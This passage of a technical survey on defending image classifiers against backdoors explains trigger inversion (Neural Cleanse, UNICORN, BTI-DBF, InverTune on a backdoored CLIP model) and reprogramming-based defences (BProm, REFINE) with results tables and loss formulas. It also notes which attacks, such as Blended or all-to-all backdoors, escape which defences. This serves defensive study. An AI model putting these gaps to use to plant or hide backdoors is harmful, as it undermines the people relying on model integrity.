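Random guessing would score 10%, so Neural Cleanse recovered almost no information about the last three attacks. UNICORN's result for BppAttack is hard to reconcile with the UNICORN paper, where the reconstructed trigger worked on 99.33% of unseen images. The two papers use different measures, and methods usually do better when tested by their designers than when tested as competitors. When Xu, Huang and colleagues removed the first step of BTI-DBF, its score fell to 68% on BadNets and 24% on WaNet.

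### Training a purifier to undo the trigger

Knowing the trigger does not yet protect the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to filter out suspicious inputs and to repair the weights. BTI-DBF can also be used to repair a model, but its pre-processing version leaves the weights alone and trains a second U-Net, the purifier P, to reverse the generator. The defender has pairs of clean and artificially triggered images, so this is an ordinary training problem with two losses:

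L_trigger = L(f(P(G(x))), y) + ‖S_a(x) − S_a(P(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − P(G(x))‖

L_clean = L(f(P(x)), y) + ‖S_a(x) − S_a(P(x))‖ + ‖x − P(x)‖

The first loss requires a purified triggered image to receive its true label, look like the clean original and produce the same features. The second applies the same requirements to clean inputs, because the purifier will process every image. Without the second loss, BA fell sharply.

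A single round often leaves the backdoor partly effective. BTI-DBF therefore trains the generator again to find triggers that still work after purification, and then trains the purifier against those. The experiments used five such rounds, which reduced the ASR for BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 16.27% to 1.23%.

### Wrong triggers and pseudo-triggers

The purifier learns to remove the trigger that the generator produces. If the attacker's trigger is different, training does not guarantee that the purifier will remove it.

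*Neural Cleanse* includes an early example of this in a repair of a model's weights. One of its face-recognition models had a square trigger covering 7% of the image. The search found a pattern less than a tenth as large, in a different place, that activated the same backdoor. The researchers then deleted the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed pattern. After that, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair only with the reconstructed trigger would have wrongly concluded that it had succeeded.

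Chen and colleagues show the same problem for BTI-DBF as a pre-processing defence. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, and the purifier removed the patch. For Blended, the reconstructed pattern looked quite different from the Hello Kitty cartoon, and the purified images were poor.

The search can also find a pattern unrelated to the backdoor. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small changes computed to cause a wrong answer, and some of these work on almost any image. Chen and colleagues call such a pattern a pseudo-trigger when an inversion method returns it as the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse produces pseudo-triggers routinely, since it finds a working pattern for every class and at most a few classes have a backdoor. Its outlier test relies on the real trigger being much smaller than the other patterns. It flagged 23 classes without a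 backdoor in the face-recognition model because smaller changes were enough to make the model predict them than for most classes.

A purifier trained on a pseudo-trigger learns to alter features that the model uses for clean images, which can lower BA, and may leave the attacker's trigger unchanged. UNICORN's constraint on internal activations and BTI-DBF's first step are both meant to exclude pseudo-triggers, but neither can guarantee this because the defender has no triggered image to compare with the reconstructed trigger.

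### Results against the seven attacks

Chen and colleagues tested all three methods on the same attacks and datasets as ShrinkPad, ZIP and BDMAE. Neural Cleanse and UNICORN do not include a purifier, so the researchers added one, following the BTI-DBF procedure. Each cell shows BA, then ASR, in per cent. Without a defence, BA was 91–94% on CIFAR-10 and 65–72% on the ImageNet subset.

| Dataset | Attack | Neural Cleanse + purifier | UNICORN + purifier | BTI-DBF |
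|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 76.44 / 37.40 | 86.08 / 22.96 | 89.14 / 5.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 87.28 / 89.47 | 84.09 / 53.46 | 87.44 / 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 83.81 / 6.24 | 85.59 / 6.67 | 88.64 / 4.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | PhysicalBA | 89.00 / 52.36 | 90.04 / 41.04 | 91.74 / 9.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | BATT | 72.28 / 5.88 | 74.99 / 0.87 | 89.89 / 4.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 83.60 / 38.66 | 75.10 / 1.89 | 89.52 / 88.92 |
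| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch | 85.45 / 31.49 | 68.79 / 9.59 | 88.94 / 45.99 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 63.44 / 61.93 | 51.96 / 88.90 | 64.32 / 6.17 |
| ImageNet | Blended | 62.68 / 96.90 | 60.64 / 98.00 | 65.44 / 97.67 |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 62.20 / 91.80 | 61.64 / 94.86 | 65.56 / 92.17 |
| ImageNet | PhysicalBA | 71.00 / 98.74 | 67.00 / 56.26 | 73.60 / 7.60 |
| ImageNet | BATT | 62.92 / 0.65 | 68.56 / 41.86 | 72.00 / 6.94 |
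| ImageNet | Label-Consistent | 62.88 / 66.99 | 58.92 / 28.52 | 65.96 / 73.81 |
| ImageNet | Adaptive-Patch | 62.80 / 91.92 | 61.04 / 90.13 | 67.32 / 93.35 |

BTI-DBF reduced clean accuracy (BA) only slightly, by two to four points on CIFAR-10 and by less than two on ImageNet, where BA sometimes rose. But it brought the ASR below 10% in only seven of the fourteen cases, and it failed against Blended, Label-Consistent and Adaptive-Patch on both datasets.

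BTI-DBF's clearest advantage is against BATT, the rotation trigger that ShrinkPad, ZIP and BDMAE hardly affected. The ASR fell to 4.80% and 6.94%, but this may depend on the network. In further CIFAR-10 tests with BTI-DBF, BATT's ASR was 3.63% on DenseNet-121, 13.13% on VGG-16 and 98.73% on a vision transformer. Blended's ASR was at least 36.97% on all three.

Neural Cleanse was designed for patches, yet on CIFAR-10 its purifier left the BadNets patch with an ASR of 37.40% while nearly eliminating WaNet and BATT, whose triggers its formula cannot express. For BATT, at least, the low ASR came with a 20-point loss of BA, so the purifier may have distorted the images enough to break a delicate trigger. The weak result on patches may have to do with the added purifier. The repeated rounds in BTI-DBF require a generator that can search again after each purification, and the description of the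 experiments does not mention such rounds for Neural Cleanse or UNICORN. The results for these two methods are therefore better evidence about how they perform with an added purifier than about the original methods.

### Why BTI-DBF did better in its own paper

Xu, Huang and colleagues report an ASR below 10% for their purifier in all 16 main tests. The next table compares their figures with those of Chen and colleagues for the attacks both papers cover, with BA first and ASR second.

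| Dataset | Attack | Xu, Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 90.28 / 1.23 | 89.14 / 5.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 89.13 / 1.00 | 87.44 / 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 89.14 / 1.60 | 88.64 / 4.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 90.02 / 1.11 | 89.52 / 88.92 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 68.63 / 7.90 | 64.32 / 6.17 |
| ImageNet | Blended | 68.87 / 1.41 | 65.44 / 97.67 |
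| ImageNet | WaNet | 69.36 / 0.14 | 65.56 / 92.17 |

The choice of trigger may explain the Blended results. Both papers use a 10% overlay, but the BTI-DBF experiments overlay random noise and the REFINE experiments a cartoon. Noise looks unlike the content of almost any photograph, so a purifier can learn to smooth it away without recovering the exact pattern. A faint cartoon is harder to separate from the picture because its outlines and patches of colour resemble those of real objects.

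This doesn't account for the other gaps. Both teams used the default settings for WaNet, yet on ImageNet the ASR was 0.14% in one paper, which used a subset of 100 classes, and 92.17% in the other, which used a different subset of 50. The difference in subsets seems too small to explain that gap. For Label-Consistent, the patch was 2×2 pixels in one paper and 3×3 in the other. As with ZIP, the way the model in the REFINE experiments learned its backdoor is probably part of the reason. Carelessness with an unfamiliar method is a less likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues used the published BTI-DBF code and three of them had also worked on the BTI-DBF paper.

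BTI-DBF did well in several harder tests by its designers. The ASR was 4.97% with a 15×15 patch, which covers more than a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image, and at most 5.72% in "all-to-all" attacks, which shift each class to the next one instead of using a single target. The researchers also attacked the method's first step by training a model whose backdoor features could classify clean images too. This should make benign and backdoor features hard to separate, but the ASR after purification was only 5.32%.

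Neither paper reports PA for these defences. It should be high when the reconstruction is good, because the purifier's training rewards the true label on triggered images.

### What a reconstructed trigger is good for

Even an imperfect reconstruction can give a defender useful information. If Neural Cleanse finds no outlier, the user has some reason to run the model without pre-processing and keep its full accuracy. If it finds one, the user learns which predictions to distrust and roughly what to look for in the inputs, and has grounds to complain to the supplier. The reconstruction also helps repair the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues briefly retrained each of their six backdoored models on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels, and the ASR of the real trigger fell below 7% in all of them. For the four BadNets models, the same retraining on clean images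 alone left the ASR above 93%. A purifier by itself gives none of this information, and neither does REFINE, which treats every model as if it had a backdoor.

Inversion also needs relatively few images. UNICORN used 100 for CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and still worked reasonably well with 1%. REFINE's experiments use much larger sets, although its images need no labels. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a detector that can use random noise instead of clean images. It searches for changes to the noise that strongly activate the model's neurons, since these changes tend to produce unusually high activations in a backdoored model. This can detect a backdoor, but a purifier would still need real images to learn to leave them intact.

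A newer method turns pseudo-triggers into a clue. CLIP matches images with free text, so it has no fixed list of classes for a defender to try one by one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, compute a single adversarial perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general, without aiming at any class. They then compare the model's predictions with and without it. The label whose frequency rises most is the suspected target:

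y_t = argmax over y of ( P_perturbed(y) − P_clean(y) ).

A backdoor makes its target label unusually easy to reach, even for a perturbation that looks nothing like the trigger. In a CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor, images with the real trigger and images with such a perturbation formed separate clusters, but both were closest to the text of the target label. Such a pseudo-trigger can therefore reveal the target label but be useless as a training example for a purifier.

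Once InverTune has the label, it searches for a mask and a pattern much as Neural Cleanse does, but it compares images with text instead of using class scores. It then retrains only the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger. On ImageNet, this reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. The method used 50,000 clean images, most of them for the first two steps, since the retraining needed only 64. InverTune is not a pre-processing defence because it repairs the model. However, its first two steps leave the weights unchanged, and a defender could in principle use the resulting trigger to train a purifier instead.

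## Model reprogramming with a learned border, as a new use for a model and as a backdoor test

Model reprogramming makes a frozen network do a new task by changing its inputs and giving its outputs new meanings. It began as a way to misuse other people's models, and early versions changed the input only by drawing a fixed pattern around it. REFINE instead uses a network that rewrites the whole image. Researchers have tried the older, border-only form as a backdoor defence and as a test for backdoors. The test assumes that backdoored models are hard to reprogram, which seems at first to be a problem for REFINE because it relies on reprogramming them.

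### Reading digits with a photo classifier

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They put each 28×28-pixel digit in the centre of a 299×299 picture, the size the networks take as input, and filled the rest with a coloured pattern that was the same for every digit. They then assigned the first ten ImageNet classes, all fish or birds, to the ten digits. If "ostrich" stands for 9, for example, a network that classifies the framed picture as an ostrich has classified the digit as a 9.

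*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) gives the general form of such a system. If *f* is the frozen network and *g* the new task, the aim is to find an input map and an output map such that

g(x) ≈ h_out( f( h_in(x) ) ).

In the digit experiment, the input map adds a border B to the picture X, which contains the digit *x* surrounded by zeros:

h_in(x) = X + B, with B = tanh(W ⊙ M).

The mask M is 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else, ⊙ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel, and tanh keeps the result within the range of valid pixel values. The output map is the fixed list that pairs classes with digits. Training therefore changes only W, which has about 266,000 useful entries, and leaves the network's weights alone. It minimises

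−log p( class assigned to y | X + B ) + λ‖W‖²,

where *y* is the correct digit and *p* is the probability that the network gives to the class standing for it. The second term discourages large values in W, to reduce overfitting.

After this treatment, six ImageNet networks correctly classified between 95.0% and 97.5% of unseen digits, but only 58.6% to 69.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 97% when Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so the digits did not need to look like anything in a photograph.

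A fixed border can do this, even though it adds the same numbers to every picture, because a deep network is non-linear and the border can alter the effect of the digit's pixels in later layers. In a linear model, the score for each class would be the sum of one term for the digit and another for the border, so the border could make the model favour some classes but could not change how it responds to the digit.

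The network's earlier training also matters. With random weights instead of trained ones, five of the six networks reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on the digits, although the sixth reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that badly scaled random weights may explain the low scores. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* treats the effect of training on reprogramming as a central question, and the backdoor test described below depends on whether poisoned training makes a network harder to reprogram.

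Learning the border in this way requires the model's weights, because training must calculate how each border pixel affects the output. Tsai, Chen and Ho removed this requirement in *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (2020) with a method called BAR. It changes the border slightly in several random directions, queries the model with each version, and estimates from the outputs which direction reduces the error. BAR also assigns several old classes to each new one and averages their scores. The researchers used it to make an ImageNet network recognise autism from brain-scan data on about 1,000 people. Accuracy was 70.33%, compared with 72.99% for a border trained with full access and 52.88% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same network. They also reprogrammed a commercial content-moderation service for this task, reaching 67.32% accuracy with queries that cost $23.04. Pin-Yu Chen later worked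 on REFINE.

### The border as a backdoor defence

A defender could use the same technique to reprogram a model for its original task. Chen and colleagues tried this on backdoored ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives BA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | BadNets | WaNet | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.18 / 100 | 91.29 / 99.91 | 92.54 / 99.93 |
| Learned border | 75.51 / 3.36 | 74.49 / 25.76 | 75.49 / 5.87 |
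| REFINE | 90.50 / 1.05 | 90.64 / 1.93 | 90.87 / 1.76 |

The last column is less certain than the others because the paper's text calls the third attack BATT. The border lowered clean accuracy by about 16 points and still failed to stop more than a quarter of the WaNet images.

A trigger can survive because the mask is 0 over the whole picture, so the border never changes the pixels inside it. Tsai and colleagues point out that the embedded data stay intact, and this is harmless for a medical scan. In a triggered image, however, the trigger stays intact too. The border can only influence how the network responds to the trigger, and training on clean images does not optimise it to weaken that response.

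The low ASR for BadNets then needs another explanation, which may be how the border is added. A CIFAR-10 model takes 32×32 images, so the defender presumably has to shrink the picture or cover its edges to fit a border. Shrinking would move the 3×3 patch away from its corner, and covering the edges would hide it. WaNet's warp runs through the whole picture, so it would survive either change better. ShrinkPad, which adds a plain black border, left a similar gap between these two attacks.

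ShrinkPad also kept BA at about 84%, so the learned border did worse on clean images than a black one. The picture may have had to shrink further to make room for the learned border, or the border may also have had to work with a new assignment of labels. In either case, one fixed pattern gives the defender little control. Elsayed and colleagues describe their border as equivalent to a change in the constants that the network's first layer adds to its results. Its effect can differ between a frog and a ship only because of how the frozen layers process it.

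### BProm: poor reprogramming as a sign of a backdoor

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, use reprogramming to test whether a model has a backdoor. They call the learned border a visual prompt and use "visual prompting" and "model reprogramming" interchangeably. Their method, BProm, needs only the confidence scores that the model returns for each image. A trigger inversion method such as Neural Cleanse can also detect backdoors, but it needs the model's weights.

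Filters for suspicious inputs assume that the model has a backdoor, which is one reason to test the model first. Huang and colleagues ran two such filters on clean models, and the filters did no better than guessing. A user who applied one to a clean model would reject harmless images with no security benefit.

BProm relies on how a classifier arranges its classes. The network turns each image into features, and each class occupies a region in the space of possible features. In a backdoored model, the target label's region borders all the others, because the trigger must be able to move any image into it. The researchers argue that this distortion makes it harder for a prompt to match the classes of a new task to those of the old one. A reprogrammed backdoored model should then be less accurate than a reprogrammed clean model.

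To test a suspect CIFAR-10 classifier, the defender takes four steps:

1. Train 20 stand-in models, called shadow models, on a small set of clean, labelled CIFAR-10 images. Ten of them are clean and ten get a BadNets backdoor.
2. Learn a prompt that makes each shadow model classify STL-10, another set of photographs with ten classes. Do the same for the suspect model, using a search method that works from queries alone.
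3. Run the same STL-10 test images through all the prompted shadow models, and train a second classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones by their confidence scores. This classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
4. Apply the random forest to the scores of the prompted suspect model.

The final verdict therefore comes from the random forest, not from comparing accuracy with a threshold. Low accuracy is the reason to expect the two groups to differ, but the forest can use any pattern in the scores that separates them.

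Prompted CIFAR-10 models with one target label classified 32.86% of STL-10 images correctly, compared with 23.38% for models with three target labels. For the Blended attack, raising the share of poisoned training images from 5% to 20% reduced accuracy from 52.97% to 39.85%. Both trends fit the theory, but the comparisons include no clean models, so they do not show how much of the error comes from the backdoor rather than the border's limits.

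### How well BProm detects backdoors

Huang and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the main tests, with 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, BProm averaged 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on GTSRB across eight attacks. MM-BD, another method that assesses the whole model, averaged 0.838 and 0.667. The random forest's only training examples of backdoors came from BadNets, so it detected seven kinds of backdoor that were not in its training data.

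BProm used a tenth of the test set as clean data, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, and still separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly with 100. Twenty shadow models were enough in these tests, but two gave an AUROC of only 0.667 for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. Preparing 20 ResNet-18 shadow models and the random forest took 4.8 hours on one graphics card. Scores were slightly lower on larger images, averaging 0.979 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.957 on ImageNet. The lowest ImageNet score was 0.830, for the Adaptive-Patch attack.

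Some of BProm's results are hard to reconcile. In the main tests, the Blended attack poisoned only 0.3% of the training images, and BProm detected it perfectly. In a separate experiment with 5% poisoned, AUROC fell to 0.607, barely better than guessing, although the backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered images. More poisoning should distort the model more and make it easier to detect. In another experiment, BProm perfectly identified models whose backdoor had an ASR of 1.6%. BProm may be detecting traces of poisoned training whether or not the backdoor works, in which case it would sometimes flag a nearly harmless model.

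The choice of the other dataset can also matter. When SVHN house numbers replaced STL-10, AUROC for WaNet on traffic signs was 0.500. BProm was also less reliable against attacks that leave the poisoned images' labels correct, such as Label-Consistent, with scores as low as 0.78.

BProm's main acknowledged weakness is the all-to-all backdoor, which has no single target label. Huang and colleagues report that BProm performs poorly on these backdoors and attribute this to the attacker's greater control over the distortion. This difficulty is expected from the theory, because no single class has to border on all the others. An attacker who knows about BProm can choose this kind of backdoor. BTI-DBF, however, performed well against such backdoors in its designers' tests.

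### Whether BProm's finding conflicts with REFINE

REFINE defends a backdoored model by reprogramming it and keeps BA at about 90% on CIFAR-10, even though the backdoor test relies on backdoored models reprogramming badly. The two methods require very different things of the frozen model, and the border-only defence's requirements fall between theirs.

| | BProm | Learned border as defence | REFINE |
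|---|---|---|---|
| Task | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with reshuffled classes |
| Change to the input | Fixed border | Fixed border | U-Net rewrites each image |
| Accuracy of backdoored CIFAR-10 models | 23–53% | about 75% | about 90% |

STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but its photographs come from a different source, and the model has never learned to classify them. REFINE instead uses images like those in the model's own training set. The model can already tell these apart, so the defence only has to direct each class to a different output.

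REFINE also has an advantage in its training data. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, while REFINE's main experiments use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. REFINE takes its labels from the suspect model's predictions, so its training never requires a distinction the model cannot make. BProm's prompts, by contrast, have to reproduce human labels for unfamiliar images.

The flexibility of the input change probably matters most for a defence. A border is the same for every image, whereas a U-Net can change every pixel based on the image's content. In principle, the U-Net could recognise a frog itself and produce whatever picture the frozen model most reliably assigns to the required class. An awkward arrangement of classes inside the model would then matter much less. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, replacing the border with REFINE raised BA by about 15 points on models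 with the same backdoors. The rest of the gap to BProm's figures presumably comes from the task and the data, although the two teams also trained their models differently.

The findings are therefore compatible. BProm needs only a difference between clean and backdoored models under a weak form of reprogramming, and that difference could almost disappear under a stronger one. In the border experiment, REFINE's BA was within two points of the undefended model's for all three attacks, so the backdoor is unlikely to have lowered it much. A direct test would apply the same border and the same U-Net to clean and backdoored copies of one model. If the theory behind BProm is right, the backdoored copy should do clearly worse than the clean one with the border and about equally well with the U-Net. BProm's detector would then depend on the same inflexibility that makes a border a poor defence.

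## How REFINE works

REFINE replaces the border with a U-Net that redraws the whole image, and it gives each of the frozen model's output classes a new name. An image passes through three parts in order:

y = M( F( T(x, θ) ) ).

Here *x* is the image, T is the input transformation module (the U-Net) with weights θ, F is the suspect model, M is the label remapping, and *y* is the final list of class scores. Training changes only θ, so the suspect model keeps its original weights, including any backdoor. The defender picks M at random before training and doesn't change it afterwards.

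REFINE does not require the defender to know the trigger, the target label or whether the model has a backdoor. Chen and colleagues also place no limits on how the attacker planted the backdoor, so the attacker may have controlled the whole training process.

### The U-Net and the label remapping

A U-Net compresses a picture into smaller arrays of features and then expands them into a new picture of the original size. Shortcuts from the compressing half to the expanding half carry fine detail across, so a U-Net can easily learn to copy its input. The blog post *论文复现* ("Paper Reproduction") shows parts of REFINE's code, which clips the U-Net's output pixels to between 0 and 1.

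REFINE's U-Net may turn a photograph into something unrecognisable as long as the frozen model assigns the result to the required class, because REFINE's training does not penalise differences from the original image. BTI-DBF also purifies images with a U-Net, but its training penalises every difference between the purified image and the clean original.

The label remapping is a fixed rule f_L that assigns each output class l̃ of the frozen model to a final label l. It uses every label exactly once and never assigns a class to itself, so l̃ ≠ l. For one CIFAR-10 model, Chen and colleagues used this rule:

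| Frozen model's output | Final label |
|---|---|
| airplane | cat |
| automobile | deer |
| bird | automobile |
| cat | ship |
| deer | frog |
| dog | bird |
| frog | horse |
| horse | truck |
| ship | airplane |
| truck | dog |

M moves each score to a different class without changing its value. If M sends "airplane" to "cat" and the frozen model gives "airplane" a score of 0.93, the final score for "cat" is 0.93. With ten classes, there are 1,334,961 such rules. The defender draws one at random for each defence, so the attacker can't know it when planting the backdoor.

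Reprogramming for an unrelated task often needs a looser mapping between old and new classes. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) reprogrammed speech-command models to classify other signals, such as heart traces. Like BAR, it assigned several old classes to each new one, which worked better than assigning only one. REFINE keeps the same set of classes, so it can map them one-to-one.

### One photograph from start to finish

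Suppose the input is a clean photograph of a cat. Under the rule above, only the output "airplane" leads to the final label "cat", so the U-Net has to turn the photograph into a picture that the frozen model classifies as an airplane. The invented scores below compare a U-Net that copies its input with one that has learned the task.

| U-Net | Frozen model's scores | Final label | Final score for "cat" |
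|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the photograph | cat 0.95, airplane 0.01 | ship | 0.01 |
| Has learned the task | airplane 0.93, cat 0.01 | cat | 0.93 |

The transformed image doesn't have to look like an airplane to a person. Chen and colleagues show examples from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report that a person couldn't recognise anything in them, although images from the same class resemble one another.

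Now suppose the photograph carries a trigger whose target label is "automobile". Without a defence, the model classifies the cat as an automobile. With REFINE, if the U-Net removes the trigger, the frozen model outputs "airplane", which the remapping turns into the correct label, "cat". If the trigger survives and activates the backdoor, the frozen model outputs "automobile", which the remapping turns into "deer". The attacker gets the intended label only if the frozen model outputs "bird", but the poisoned training did not link the trigger to birds.

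The remapping thus keeps the model from giving the attacker's chosen label even when the U-Net fails to remove the trigger, but the cat still gets a wrong label. ASR is low whether or not the U-Net removes the trigger, while PA is high only if it does. The code in *论文复现* also counts how many triggered images receive a second label, apparently the one to which the remapping moves the target, but it logs only the ordinary ASR.

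### Training with pseudo-labels

The U-Net needs to know which final label each training image should get, but the defender's images have no labels. The suspect model supplies them. For a batch of images X, the pseudo-labels are

Ȳ = arg max F(X),

which means the class with the highest score for each original, untransformed image. The backdoor stays inactive on clean images, so these predictions are about as reliable as the model's clean accuracy.

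The U-Net also learns the model's ordinary mistakes. If the frozen model classifies a training image of a cat as a dog, the U-Net learns to turn that image into one that leads to "dog". A triggered image in the training set would do more harm, because its pseudo-label would be the attacker's target label and the U-Net would learn to preserve the attack. REFINE therefore needs clean training images, although they can be unlabelled.

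Chen and colleagues train the U-Net from random initial weights. For each batch, the procedure is as follows:

1. Transform the images with the U-Net: X̃ = T(X, θ).
2. Classify the transformed images with the frozen model: Ỹ = F(X̃).
3. Move the scores to their new labels: Y = M(Ỹ).
4. Classify the original images with the frozen model to get the pseudo-labels Ȳ.
5. Compute a loss from the final scores, the pseudo-labels and the transformed images.
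6. Adjust θ to reduce the loss.

As with a learned border, the adjustment requires access to the frozen model's weights but leaves them unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues went through the training images 150 times in batches of 256, making about 29,000 weight updates. They started with a learning rate of 0.01 and reduced it by a fifth after 100 passes and again after 130.

### The cross-entropy loss

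The total loss has two parts:

L_refine = L_ce + λ·L_sup.

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, L_sup is the supervised contrastive loss, and λ sets the weight of the contrastive part. The cross-entropy loss is

L_ce = −(1/N) · Σ_i ȳ_i · log(y_i),

where N is the number of images in the batch and *i* runs over them. The vector ȳ_i represents the pseudo-label of image *i*, with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. The vector y_i holds the final scores after remapping. Because of the zeros, only the score for the pseudo-label counts.

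For the cat in the invented example, the loss is −log(0.01), or about 4.6, when the U-Net copies the photograph and −log(0.93), or about 0.07, once it has learned the task. Minimising this loss makes the U-Net, frozen model and remapping together reproduce the frozen model's own predictions on clean images, even though the U-Net changes the images and the remapping reassigns the classes.

### The supervised contrastive loss

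The contrastive part works on the transformed images themselves. It makes images with the same pseudo-label more alike and images with different pseudo-labels less alike:

L_sup = Σ_{i∈I} (−1/|P(i)|) · Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(x̃_i·x̃_p / τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(x̃_i·x̃_a / τ) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- I is the set of all images in the batch.
- x̃_i is transformed image *i*, written as one long list of pixel values.
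- A(i) contains every image in the batch except *i*.
- P(i) contains the images in A(i) that have the same pseudo-label as *i*, and |P(i)| is their number.
- The dot product x̃_i·x̃_p measures how similar two transformed images are.
- τ, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

In a batch of two cats and a ship, with τ = 0.2, the first cat might have a similarity of 0.9 to the other cat and 0.5 to the ship. The fraction inside the logarithm is then e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^2.5), or about 0.88, and the first cat contributes 0.13 to the loss. If the ship and the other cat are equally similar to the first cat, the fraction drops to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69. The U-Net can reduce this loss by producing cat images that are more similar to each other or ship images that are less similar to the cats.

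Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) developed the formula in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* for training image classifiers. They also tried a version that averages over the matching images inside the logarithm, but it reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% for the version REFINE uses.

Khosla and colleagues applied the loss to short numerical summaries of the images, which a network learned during training, so two photographs of cats could look entirely different and still have similar summaries. REFINE applies it to the transformed images themselves, so those from the same class have to match pixel by pixel. This probably explains why they look alike.

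The code printed in *论文复现* scales each transformed image to length 1 before the comparison, a step that is not in the REFINE paper's formula. Without it, the U-Net could change the dot products by making images brighter or darker. Since no pixel is negative, the similarity of two scaled images lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if no pixel value is above zero in both images, so the U-Net can lower the loss by using different pixels and colours for different classes.

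The code also enters every image twice, so each image has at least one match in its batch. Without the duplicates, a small batch could contain images with no other image from their class. P(i) would be empty for these images, and the formula would divide by zero. This would affect, on average, about 28% of the images in each batch of 64, the size Chen and colleagues use for the 50-class ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, an image has about 25 others from its class in a batch of 256.

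The paper calls both λ and τ the "temperature parameter" and gives a single value of 0.1 for training. In the code, the weight λ is 0.1. Chen and colleagues introduce the contrastive loss to strengthen the defence, but in their ablation, which removes one component at a time, it mainly helps to preserve clean accuracy.

### Why the labels have to change

Without the remapping, the U-Net could solve the training task by simply copying its input. Each image's pseudo-label is the frozen model's own prediction for that image, so an unchanged image always produces a matching prediction, and the cross-entropy loss is close to zero wherever the model is confident. Copying would leave BA unchanged, but it would also let every trigger through.

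The training images contain no triggers, so the cross-entropy loss doesn't favour a U-Net that removes triggers over one that copies them. The shortcuts in a U-Net also make copying easy to learn. The contrastive loss puts some pressure on the U-Net to change the images, because two ordinary cat photographs rarely match pixel by pixel. This pressure is apparently not enough, since ASR stayed above 60% for six of the seven attacks when Chen and colleagues left out the remapping.

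The remapping gives every class a different label, so if the U-Net copied its input, none of the resulting labels would match the pseudo-labels. An unchanged cat would be labelled a ship, and an unchanged ship an airplane. To match the pseudo-labels, the U-Net has to change each image enough that the frozen model puts it in a different class.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid the trade-off between removing triggers and keeping accuracy. REFINE does not have to preserve the features by which the model recognises frogs, because the model is meant to classify the transformed frog as a deer.

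By this argument, the U-Net must change the image, but the change could be small. The U-Net could in principle learn to add a faint adversarial perturbation that makes the frozen model classify a cat as an airplane, while leaving the rest of the photograph, including any trigger, intact. If the backdoor then overrode the perturbation, the triggered cat would end up labelled as a deer, and ASR would still be close to zero.

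The contrastive loss makes this outcome less likely, because photographs with faint patterns on them would still look as different from each other as before. The unrecognisable transformed images also suggest that the U-Net makes large changes. Measuring PA would settle this more directly, since it would show whether the defended model classifies cat images containing the trigger as cats.

### Theorem 1

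Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical motivation for changing the output classes. Their Theorem 1 concerns any pre-processing method T and any classifier F with K classes. If x̃ = T(x) is the processed version of an image *x*, the theorem states that

E ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α·√K · W₁(μ, μ̃).

The left side is the average distance between the model's class probabilities before and after processing. On the right, μ is the distribution of the model's raw scores (before softmax turns them into probabilities) for the original images, and μ̃ is the corresponding distribution for the processed images.

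W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between these two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

The constant α is the largest value of Φ(x̃|x)/Φ(x̃), where Φ(x̃) is the overall probability density of a processed image x̃, and Φ(x̃|x) is its density given the original image x. If the processed image did not depend on the original, α would be 1.

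Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to triggered images. A defence has to change the model's predictions for these images, so the left side must be large. They argue that existing defences keep the output scores close to their original values to preserve accuracy. The right side is then small, which limits how far the predictions can change. REFINE assigns new meanings to the outputs, so it can move the scores much further and raise the limit.

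The proof follows a lemma in *Voice2Series*, which gives the same bound without α for two independently drawn inputs. Yang, Tsai and Chen used the lemma to argue that reprogramming works well when W₁ is small, meaning that the model's scores for the reprogrammed signals have a similar distribution to its scores for the spoken commands it was trained on. In one of their training runs, the test loss and an approximation of this distance followed a similar trend. Chen and colleagues instead want a large distance between the scores of triggered images before and after the defence.

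### Problems with the theorem

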